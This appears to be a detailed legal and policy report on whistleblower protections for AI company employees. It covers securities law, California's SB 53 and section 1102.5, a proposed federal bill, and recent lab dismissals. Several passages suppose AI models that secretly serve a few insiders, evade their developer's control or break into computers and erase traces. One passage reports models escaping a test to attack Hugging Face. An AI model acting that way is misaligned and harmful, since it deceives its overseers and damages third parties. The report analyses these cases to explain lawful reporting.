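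The whistleblowers' law firm listed its allegations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It said that OpenAI's agreements:

- banned disparagement without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- required the company's consent before an employee could disclose confidential information to federal authorities
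- required employees to keep secret agreements that themselves contained securities violations
- made employees give up whistleblower awards

The claim about awards looks the strongest, because the SEC later fined Foot Locker for a clause very similar to the one in OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement. The claims that OpenAI's contracts blocked reports altogether look weaker. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarises the letter as saying that employees could not communicate with the SEC about violations, but the same exit agreement expressly allowed them to. The complaint may have relied on other contracts, which the whistleblowers' lawyers have kept confidential.

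According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), the firm cited three federal laws: Dodd-Frank (the basis for Rule 21F-17), the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The trade-secrets law is relevant because it directs employers to mention its whistleblower immunity in their confidentiality agreements.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, and to make the company tell all current and former employees about the violations and their right to report. They also asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and order it to correct its culture of secrecy. OpenAI told The Washington Post that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from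 its exit process.

No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated the complaint and closed the matter, or never investigated at all. OpenAI's voluntary changes would not have prevented a fine, since Foot Locker paid one after dropping its clause. But at Foot Locker's rate, the fine would have been only $1 million for every 1,000 agreements. An order to notify former employees would probably have mattered more, because OpenAI's own messages had not reached some of them.

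### Two protections against retaliation

The SEC pays awards for successful reports, and Rule 21F-17 bars contracts that impede reporting, but neither helps an employee who has lost their job for reporting. The relevant protections are one provision in Dodd-Frank and one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which cover different reports.

Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported suspected securities violations to the SEC, as the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had reported suspected violations to senior managers, and the company fired him. He had not gone to the SEC, so he was not a "whistleblower" as Dodd-Frank defines the term. He had also missed Sarbanes-Oxley's deadline for complaining to the Labor Department.

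Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, but generally only at companies that have listed shares or must file public reports with the SEC.

| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers does it cover? | Public and private | Mainly public companies and their subsidiaries |
| Must the employee have told the SEC? | Yes, in writing | No, telling a supervisor is enough |
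| Where does a claim start? | Federal court | The Labor Department, within 180 days |
| How much lost pay can the employee recover? | Double | The amount lost |
| Can a contract signed earlier force the case into arbitration? | Often | No |

These laws can easily leave employees of private companies unprotected. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells a manager on 1 March that the company is misleading its investors. If the engineer tells the SEC by 29 June, the report will be treated as made on 1 March for the purposes of an award. But if the company fires the engineer on 15 March, before they have told the SEC, Dodd-Frank gives no protection, because the grace period applies only to the award. An engineer in California could still sue under section 1102.5, which covers internal reports of a breach of federal law, but a colleague in another state might have no claim. It is safest to write to the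 SEC before speaking to a manager, or at the same time.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court made claims under Sarbanes-Oxley easier to win. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to skew his reports. UBS fired him soon afterwards. A jury ruled in his favour, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been asked to find that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee doesn't need to prove such intent and, as under SB 53, only has to show that the report contributed to the firing.

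This greatly helps an employee whose manager never put a motive in writing, but the process can still take years. UBS fired Murray in 2012, and in 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial because of a different error in the jury's instructions.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in what Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called the largest public offering ever. The offering brought its staff under Sarbanes-Oxley. If the company had fired an employee in October for telling a manager that it was misleading investors, the employee would have had no claim under the Act, but they would have one if the same thing happened in December.

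The change is smaller than it sounds for staff in California, because Section 1102.5 already protected internal reports of securities fraud and Dodd-Frank already protected reports to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley adds a right to avoid arbitration, which may matter a good deal to someone whose contract requires arbitration. It also protects Anthropic's employees in states with weaker laws.

Employees also have more to report once their lab is listed on a stock exchange. A listed company must publish audited accounts every year, update investors every quarter and disclose certain major events within days. Each filing contains statements that an employee may know to be false. The board's audit committee, made up of independent directors, must also have a way to receive anonymous complaints from staff about questionable accounting or auditing. The law doesn't require the company to let employees use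 it to report a dangerous model.

The other leading American labs were already public or belonged to public companies, except for OpenAI:

| Company | Status in early December 2026 | Does Sarbanes-Oxley protect internal reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Yes, for staff in the United States |
| Meta | Listed | Yes |
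| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private, but preparing to list | Not yet |

Many Google DeepMind researchers would have to rely on British law, because the company is based in London and courts have generally refused to apply Sarbanes-Oxley to people who work abroad. xAI's staff gained protection when its parent, SpaceX, went public in June, raising $75 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

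OpenAI submitted confidential preliminary paperwork for a listing the same month (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It had evidently not listed by 19 November, when *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) described Anthropic as the first exclusively AI company to go public. A confidential filing does not bring a company under Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower section, so OpenAI's staff will gain that protection only when its offering takes effect. Courts have often read the law's coverage of contract work narrowly, so staff may not already be protected through work for a listed company such as Microsoft.

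### A danger must also deceive investors

An employee who reports a danger to the SEC has to explain how false or missing information about it misled someone who bought, sold or held the company's securities. That information must also be "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not break the main rule against misleading statements simply by saying nothing. It breaks the rule if leaving something out makes its other statements misleading. An employee who discovers that a lab poorly controls access to its unreleased models may therefore have nothing to report under that rule if the lab has never told investors how it controls access. The discovery could be evidence of fraud if the lab has assured investors that only approved teams can use the models.

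Tangermann reports that Anthropic's prospectus, which described the company to potential investors, warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee could hardly say that the company had hidden the general danger. But a warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019, Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that someone already had. An AI company could face a similar case if it warned investors that it might lose control of a model without mentioning that it already had.

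Materiality is harder to show at the largest companies. Tangermann puts Anthropic's market value at over $1.3 trillion. If a flaw in a model killed 20 people and cost the company $100 million in settlements, the loss would be less than 0.01% of that value. Investors might still care, because the deaths could bring new regulation or drive away customers, but the employee would have to make that argument. Under the federal AI bill, the danger to those 20 people could be enough by itself.

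Both Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. Sarbanes-Oxley also covers reports of mail, wire and bank fraud, which include many schemes to obtain money by deception. But an employee who reports only that a model is unsafe, without connecting this to fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules, may have no protection under either law.

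Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, showed how to turn concerns about public safety into a securities complaint. She had copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, each comparing Facebook's public statements with its own research findings. One contrasted the company's claims about removing hate speech with an internal estimate that it acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Others concerned teenagers' mental health and the company's role in spreading misinformation.

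The SEC has announced no case against Facebook based on Haugen's complaints. Her documents had much more effect through Congress and the press. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first newspaper stories, and Haugen testified to the Senate in October 2021. The following month, Ohio's attorney general sued the company on behalf of a state pension fund, alleging that it had misled investors. Dozens of states sued the company in 2023 over harm to children.

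Going to the SEC still gave Haugen a lawful way to hand internal documents to the government and a strong reply to any claim that she had simply stolen them. It did not give her the same protection for sharing them with journalists. A lab employee could follow her example, but might find it harder to release documents to the public safely, because documents about an unreleased model could be far more useful to a criminal than Facebook's research on teenagers.

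### The SEC's record in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has brought few recent cases over contracts that discourage whistleblowers. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, it fined the private investment firm Two Sigma $90 million in a case mainly about the firm's failure to fix known weaknesses in its trading models. The SEC also found that the firm had made departing employees state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Regulatory Oversight identifies the Foot Locker order of May 2026 as the first action under Rule 21F-17 since Paul Atkins became chair more than a year earlier.

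Lawyers disagree about what the Foot Locker case means. Regulatory Oversight sees it as a sign that the SEC will keep prioritizing whistleblower protection. But Ervine (2026), in *SEC Enforcement*, quotes Debevoise's view that the current Commission may bring fewer such cases while still pursuing clear violations. The size of the penalty supports Debevoise's view, since Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) calls it a significant decrease from many earlier penalties for similar violations.

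The SEC is also bringing fewer cases of every kind. It took 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, and obtained about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* notes that this was 22% fewer than the year before. Actions against public companies fell by 71%, according to research reported in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026). The SEC's leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases, but a whistleblower can receive an award only if the SEC brings a case.

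SEC whistleblower awards have recovered somewhat from a low point. In *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, Wang (2026) counts about $600 million in awards in fiscal 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By the end of the year, its awards had more than doubled from 2025, according to the headline of *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

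A few large payments account for most of the recovery. Wang found that by August, three people had received nearly 90% of the year's total, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. The largest award, more than $50 million, went to someone whose information helped show that a company had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). A lab employee who could prove that executives had lied to investors about an unreleased model would have a similar case.

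Stephen Kohn, who represents the OpenAI whistleblowers, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" defeat the purpose of the programme. As a lawyer for whistleblowers, Kohn has an interest in larger awards, but executives with millions of dollars in equity do have more to lose than most employees.

Employees can sue over retaliation under Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley even if the SEC brings few cases, but they cannot enforce Rule 21F-17 themselves. If the SEC does not act against an AI company's illegal contract, the company's employees may keep believing they have to obey it.

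## Which insider schemes could an employee lawfully report?

A California employee could lawfully report some version of each of the five test schemes today. In most cases section 1102.5 would protect the employee, because the insiders would have committed a crime or broken one of their company's duties under SB 53. SB 53's own clause on catastrophic risk would seldom help. An employee who reported covert political influence that broke no law would be unprotected even if Congress passed the federal bill.

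The table applies to reports that an employee makes on reasonable grounds to a recipient the law names. The column for SB 53's clause applies only to covered employees.

| Scheme | SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause | Section 1102.5 (breach of law) | SEC rules | S. 1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden loyalty | Arguable, if it could cause a catastrophe | Yes, if it breaches the framework or deceives customers | Only if it misleads investors | Arguable |
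| Directed break-in | Probably not | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Private trading | No | Yes, if the trades are illegal | Yes, if the trades are illegal | Yes, if the trades are illegal |
| Covert political influence | No | Only if it breaks election law or a similar law | Rarely | Only if it breaks federal law or endangers national security |
| Concealed model | Only if the model itself could cause a catastrophe | Often, through SB 53's duties | Yes, if it misleads investors | Only with a federal offence, a security lapse or a serious danger |

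### When a person directs the model

SB 53's clause on cyberattacks and other crimes covers only a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A human normally directs the model in an insider scheme, so on LawAI's reading the clause would not apply. If three executives planned to have a model shut down a city's hospitals, a safety researcher who reported the plan probably couldn't rely on this clause, but could rely on it to report that the model might attack the hospitals by itself.

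A lawyer for the researcher could answer that giving an order is different from supervising how the model carries it out. Suppose an executive types one instruction on Friday, and the model spends the weekend breaking into computers while nobody watches. A court might find that no one meaningfully supervised the attack, especially since courts must interpret SB 53 liberally. But the July 2025 draft covered attacks that a model merely assisted, and the Legislature removed those words, which suggests it meant to exclude attacks led by people. Oddly, the lawyer's argument would also leave insiders outside the clause if they checked on the model every hour, and an employee would rarely know how closely they were watching.

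Another part of the definition covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The developer is the company, so a model that secretly works for three of its employees has arguably escaped the company's control. The argument fits a hidden loyalty fairly well, because the model conceals its behaviour from everyone else, but it fits a directed break-in badly, because the model is obeying its user. The argument also gets weaker as the insiders get more senior. A company has plainly lost control of a model that a junior engineer diverts, but if the chief executive diverts it, a court may decide that the company is still in control.

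The clause does cover a human-directed scheme if it involves weapons of mass destruction. A model only has to give expert-level help in making or releasing such a weapon, so a covered employee could report executives who were using a model to design a pathogen.

Even if one of these arguments succeeded, the harm would have to meet SB 53's threshold and endanger public health or safety. Stealing a rival's best model might meet the threshold, since the California Legislature counted intangible property in the part of SB 53 that regulates companies, but it would not obviously endanger public health or safety.

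### Reporting the crime itself

The human-direction gap matters less for the break-in, because breaking into someone else's computer is a crime under both federal and California law. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, however small the harm. S. 1792 would protect the same report nationwide, as a breach of federal law committed while using AI. The SEC would normally have no interest unless the insiders stole information to trade on or the company lied to investors about the attack.

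The protection applies even if the insiders are acting against the company's wishes. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022) explains that section 1102.5 covers reports that a co-worker or third party, rather than the employer, broke the law.

The California Legislature's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) also bars employers from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law. This could be valuable early in a scheme, when the insiders still have to ask another engineer for help. S. 1792 has no such rule, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add one, along with protection for people who help a colleague make a report.

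Federal hacking law is less useful when insiders misuse a model they already have permission to use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not break the law against exceeding authorised access when he searched a licence-plate database in return for money, because his job gave him access to the database. By the same reasoning, an executive with permission to use an unreleased model does not commit that offence just by using it for private ends. The employee would have to identify another crime in what the executive did with the model.

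### Broken frameworks and false statements

No law specifically forbids training a model with a hidden loyalty, so an employee who found one would probably base a report on the company's framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Suppose a framework says that two teams must approve any change to a model's training, and an engineer sees that a few colleagues have skipped this step. The engineer can report the breach without knowing whom the model now serves, which is a great advantage because the loyalty itself may be almost impossible to detect.

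The framework helps less if the insiders had authority to approve the change themselves. It also covers only catastrophic risk, so it may have no rule against using a model to study share prices. If the company sells a secretly loyal model while telling customers that it works only for them, the employee can report a breach of consumer protection law instead.

S. 1792 might cover a hidden loyalty in two ways. An employee could call the loyalty a danger to national security, but courts would probably want evidence of what the model was likely to do and when. The employee could also argue that the loyalty is a security vulnerability because it lets someone acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means". But a court might reject this argument, since the word "acquired" suggests taking possession of a model.

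Several of SB 53's duties apply to a concealed model. A large developer's framework must cover the review of its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively inside the company. Insiders could avoid sending the state summaries of those assessments by never assessing the model, but that would probably break the framework. They would not have to publish a transparency report until they released the model.

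SB 53's ban on false statements does not specify an audience, so it appears to cover lies told to a board or a regulator as well as to the public. If a company tells the state that none of its models can help make a biological weapon while its executives hide one that can, an employee can report the lie.

But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A spokesperson who knows nothing of the concealed model may honestly repeat what the insiders say, and the company could then argue that it broke no rule. This defence is weaker if senior executives know about the scheme, because courts often treat their knowledge as the company's. It is strongest when a small group has deceived the leadership too, which is when the government most needs someone to report the scheme.

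An employee could also compare the concealed model with what the company has told its investors, and report any deception to the SEC. Under S. 1792, the employee would need to go beyond the concealment itself and point to a federal offence, such as lying to a federal agency, or show that the concealed model was poorly secured or seriously dangerous.

Reports based on frameworks and false statements depend on duties that SB 53 created and Congress may override. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) supports S. 1792 but opposes giving up state AI laws in exchange for it. The signatories argue that without those laws, employees would have fewer legal violations to report and less reason to expect the authorities to act on their concerns.

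### When the scheme breaks no law

Executives who trade on a model's findings usually break the law. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that someone who secretly trades shares on confidential information entrusted to them defrauds its source. If an unreleased model predicts that a drug company's main trial will fail, and an AI executive bets against the drug company's shares, the trade is probably illegal because the finding belongs to the executive's employer. Any employee can report the trade to the SEC.

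The Court added that there is no such fraud if the person tells the source about the planned trade. If the AI company's board had agreed to the bet, and the model had used only public data, the executive might have committed no offence. Securities law generally doesn't stop an executive from buying farmland based on a model's forecast. A different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, oversees bets on oil or wheat futures and has its own whistleblower programme.

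Covert political influence is the hardest scheme to report. Some forms are illegal. California forbids using automated online accounts that pose as people to influence a vote. Federal law bars companies from giving money directly to candidates for Congress or president, and requires disclosure of much election spending. But three insiders might change the result of a close race without breaking any law if they asked an unreleased model which argument would move each undecided voter, and volunteers then delivered those arguments in person.

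An employee who discovered this scheme would have nothing to report under section 1102.5. The scheme would not cause the deaths or property damage that SB 53 covers, and it need not deceive any investors. S. 1792 covers dangers to public safety, public health and national security, none of which clearly includes the fairness of an election. The employee might be able to argue that the scheme endangers national security if a foreign government were behind it, but probably not otherwise.

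If a company promised in its framework to control such uses, they might violate SB 53. OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a category of risk until April 2025, when the company removed that category. A court might also hold that SB 53 makes a framework binding only where it deals with catastrophic risk.

### From a first suspicion to a protected report

Suppose a research director at a large AI company in San Francisco and two colleagues are using an unreleased model to break into a rival's computers and copy its training code. Under the company's framework, staff may test a model's hacking abilities only inside an isolated network and with the security team's approval. The first person to notice anything is an engineer who schedules work on the company's computers and has no responsibility for safety.

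On 2 March the engineer sees that the model has been running for days under the label "security evaluation", with no matching entry in the approvals log. Someone may have forgotten to fill in the log, so the engineer does not yet have a reasonable basis for alleging a breach of law. The engineer could ask the security team, but a question that makes no allegation might not count as a protected report. Section 1102.5 already offers some protection, because it forbids an employer from punishing someone it believes "may disclose" a breach.

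On 9 March, network records show the model sending traffic out of the isolated network. The engineer now has good grounds to believe that the company is breaking its framework, and can safely report it.

A reasonable belief in a crime would still be hard to show. Companies often pay outsiders to test their systems by attacking them, and the engineer cannot see whether this target agreed to the attack. Courts generally ask what a reasonable person with the same training and facts would have believed. At a company where models attack computers every day for legitimate reasons, that person might first assume this was another test. If the framework did not mention isolated networks, an employee who reported the traffic at this stage would be taking a real risk.

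S. 1792 would make the engineer's position easier. A hole in the network that houses an unreleased model is a security lapse that could let someone take the model, so the engineer could report it without knowing whether anyone had authorised the attack.

On 12 March the job crashes. The engineer opens its instructions to find out why and sees that the model was told to copy the rival's training code and then erase all traces of its access from the rival's records. A company that had paid for a test would want to keep those traces. The engineer now has reasonable grounds to believe that the director is committing a crime, even if an innocent explanation turns up later.

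The law protects a report to the engineer's manager, but the manager works for the director and might warn him. The company may have opened its anonymous channel only to covered employees. The engineer therefore hires a lawyer, who reports the break-in to California's Attorney General and the FBI on 16 March. Section 1102.5 protects both reports.

On 30 March the company fires the engineer for mishandling confidential information. The engineer must show that the report contributed to the firing, which will be difficult if the managers involved say they did not know about the report. Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company rebuts the presumption.

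Section 1102.5 also forbids the company to punish the engineer's husband for her report if he works there too. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, so a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law cannot be sure that a spouse's job at the company is safe.

### What evidence may an employee take?

The company's stated reason for firing the engineer shows why employees need to be careful about what they copy. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) covers her disclosures to the lawyer, the Attorney General and the FBI, because she made them in confidence and solely to report a suspected crime. It also covers indirect reports, such as those her lawyer made to the officials for her, and documents filed in court under seal, where the public cannot read them. If she sues for retaliation, the Act lets her give the trade secret to her lawyer and use it in the case,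 as long as she files any document containing it under seal and otherwise discloses it only under a court order.

PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* notes that an employer that doesn't give employees the required notice of the immunity cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from them in a trade-secret case. It adds that the rule covers contractors and consultants but does not excuse anyone who obtains material by unauthorised means.

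The immunity covers disclosing a trade secret, but it is less clear whether it covers taking the files. Pepper Hamilton (2019), a law firm, describes a hypothetical employee who has taken documents, refuses to return them and claims immunity as a whistleblower. A federal court in Massachusetts faced a similar dispute in *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016). Loftus had taken boxes of documents from his employer, an insurance company, and given them to his lawyer. The court refused to dismiss the company's lawsuit at the outset because it did not yet know what the documents contained or whether he had used them for anything else. An employee with a good defence may therefore still have to go through an expensive lawsuit.

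The engineer is safest taking as little as possible. She could write a dated account of what she saw, with job numbers and network addresses, and copy the few records she opened in her normal work. She should not search the director's files. Copying the model's weights would be much worse, because it would create the danger that the company's security rules are supposed to prevent. An investigator who knows which records to ask for can get them from the company.

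Section 1102.5 has an exception for an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information". The company could argue that it fired the engineer for revealing a trade secret rather than for reporting a crime. The federal immunity would protect her from liability under trade secret law, but not from being fired. She could reply that a confidential report permitted by federal law doesn't violate the trade secret's confidentiality. This is the better reading, since almost everything an employee knows about an unreleased model may be a trade secret, and the exception could otherwise remove most of the section's protection.

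SB 53's whistleblower sections contain no trade-secret exception. A covered employee who reports a breach of the framework is therefore safer than a colleague who must report the same facts under section 1102.5. A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law cannot rely on the federal trade-secret immunity, which requires a suspected violation of law. SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate, and a trade-secret lawsuit would arguably be retaliation, but no court has settled the question.

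### Classified work

Different rules apply if the scheme involves a classified government project, because the trade-secret immunity does not permit anyone to reveal classified information. An employee who gives such information to someone without clearance may be committing a crime, even if that person is the employee's own lawyer or works for California's Attorney General.

SB 53 is also much weaker here, because of its exceptions for lawful federal activity and conflicting federal contracts. If a federal contract required secrecy about a model, the company could argue that SB 53 gave its employees no right to tell the state about it.

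The employee would instead have to report to someone cleared to receive the information, usually the inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside the agency concerned. Under a 1998 law, staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Congress later added protection against retaliation, which has covered contractors' staff since 2018. This route may fail if the agency's leaders are part of the scheme, since the president can dismiss inspectors general.

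Gitau and colleagues point to 41 U.S.C. 4712, which protects the staff of federal contractors and so may protect employees of a lab with ordinary federal contracts. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger breaks no law, and it allows reports to any member of Congress. A similar law protects the staff of defence contractors. Neither law allows an employee to disclose classified information through unapproved channels, and the company may dispute whether a danger unconnected with its federal work counts. But an employee outside California could use these laws without waiting for Congress to pass S. 1792.

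### Who can act on a report?

A protected report may achieve little if the person who receives it cannot make the company hand over evidence or change its behaviour.

| Recipient | Does California law protect a report to it? | Can it compel the company? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Yes | Yes, if it suspects a breach of law |
| Office of Emergency Services | Yes for a breach of law, but not clearly for a lawful danger | It has no clear power to |
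| Federal agencies | Yes | Depends on the agency |
| Congress | Probably, if a committee is investigating; unclear for a single member | Committees can, but single members cannot |
| Outside evaluators | No | No |
| The press | No | No |

The Attorney General is the best choice for most Californians who want to report a breach of law, because the office can subpoena documents and testimony and sue the company. LawAI points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. So although SB 53 protects covered employees who tell the Attorney General about a lawful catastrophic danger, the office may have no power to stop it.

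The Office of Emergency Services can compare an employee's account with the company's own summaries of the risks from its internal models, but it must restrict those summaries to staff who need to know. SB 53 expressly lets the office share incident reports and employees' reports with other agencies, but it does not mention the summaries. The office may hesitate to give the summaries to the Attorney General, who could use them to prove that the company lied. LawAI also doubts that either office yet has the specialists to judge a technical report. The Office of Emergency Services has at least begun to recruit, and someone who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others now works there.

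Federal agencies have strong powers within their own areas. The FBI can obtain search warrants in a hacking case, and the SEC can issue subpoenas over suspected fraud. But according to LawAI, no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks as such, so an employee reporting to one will do better to describe a crime than a general danger.

Congress can investigate conduct that breaks no law, so it is the most promising place to report covert political influence. Its committees can subpoena witnesses and documents, normally with the support of the chair or a majority. An employee would do better to wait until a committee opens an inquiry, because section 1102.5 protects people who give information to "any public body conducting an investigation". But the section only covers suspected breaches of law, so someone who reports lawful influence would have no right to keep their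 job, even if Congress took an interest in the subject.

Outside evaluators may understand a report better than any official, but they have only the access the company gives them and cannot demand more. In September 2026 California approved a system of independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). This may give auditors more standing with the companies. But a private auditor is not a government agency, so an employee who reported a scheme to one would probably still have no protection.

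The press cannot compel anything either, and the federal immunity does not cover disclosing trade secrets to a reporter. Yet press coverage did more than the law to end OpenAI's exit terms. An employee who wants both legal protection and public pressure could report to the government first and tell a reporter only facts that are neither confidential nor classified, though there may be very few such facts in a scheme built around a concealed model.

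## What has happened to lab employees who raised concerns?

Since 2024, OpenAI has dismissed at least five employees who had raised concerns about safety or security, and it denies that the concerns were the reason. Two other OpenAI employees warned executives to no effect, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic to warn the public. None of these cases is known to involve an insider scheme. But an employee who discovered one would face the same kinds of managers, confidentiality rules and reporting channels, and would probably consider what had happened to colleagues before deciding whether to speak.

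### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or key technical secrets. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he first shared the memo with colleagues and some of the company's leaders, then sent it to members of the board after a serious security incident. He said the human resources department gave him a formal warning for sending it to the board.

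OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and by his account the main reason it gave was a leak. He had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about future safety measures and asked for their comments. He said that he had checked it for sensitive material and that staff often shared safety ideas this way. He also said the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him "because of the security memo". In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called that remark an admission of retaliation, if true, and said he had seen no denial. OpenAI denied it in July, when a spokeswoman said that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure and disputed his description of the company's security.

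If the remark was made, it is about the best evidence of motive a fired employee could have. He might still have lost a case, because section 1102.5 protects only reports of suspected legal violations, and in 2024 an AI company with weak security was not obviously breaking any law. He would have a better chance today. Under SB 53, a memo showing that the company had ignored the security promises in its published framework would report a legal violation. S. 1792 would protect the memo even without a violation, because it covers any lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model.

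### An executive who opposed a product

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in early January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and had told colleagues that the company's safeguards against child-exploitation material were not good enough. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation absolutely false.

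Outsiders have almost no way to judge a case like this, because the alleged misconduct is unrelated to the concern and the evidence is in a confidential personnel file. Whistleblower laws do not excuse unrelated misconduct, so if the colleague's complaint was genuine and OpenAI would have fired anyone else over it, the employee's objections to the product would not prevent her dismissal. They may not have been protected reports anyway, since much of the argument was about whether a lawful product was wise.

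### Two warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports, from messages its reporters saw, that the executives ignored the warning. The executives told the employees that testing had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. According to a summary published with the article, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

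The two employees look somewhat more prescient in hindsight than they were, because a company with a large safety staff receives many warnings, and some of them will precede any accident. But this warning was specifically about the monitoring of models under test, and the models later escaped from a test.

A ban on retaliation would not have solved this problem, because it only stops a company from punishing the employee. SB 53's internal channel might have helped more. People who assess the security of models under test are probably covered employees, so they could have filed the same warning through the channel. The company would then have had to keep them informed and share the report with its officers and directors. They could also have gone to California's Attorney General, though few employees would do that while they still hoped to persuade their managers.

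The emails are a dated record of what executives knew, which is valuable now that California is suing OpenAI over the attack. That is a reason for employees to put warnings in writing even if they worry that nobody is listening.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 without any of its stock, made a much broader accusation, that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing ahead without acting responsibly, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

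Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported Coxon under their own names. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* did so anonymously. The two groups worked for different companies, and Hubinger and Marks were stating a belief about the technology rather than accusing a manager of anything. Anthropic had little reason to object to that belief, since it later gave investors a similar warning in its prospectus. Anthropic and Coxon disagree about whether the company is handling those risks responsibly.

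Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause on advanced AI, and a special committee. But the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers gave no sign of urgency, and one senior Democrat said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

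New York City's council invited Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Three of the companies agreed to come only after the council warned that it might subpoena them. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers part of any fines recovered from AI companies because of their reports, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers such a reward.

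Coxon's warning reached far more people than the two OpenAI employees' emails, although the emails described a specific fault that someone could have fixed. Coxon could speak freely partly because he revealed no secrets. Someone exposing an insider scheme would have to make details as specific as those in the emails public, and the law protects that kind of disclosure least.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

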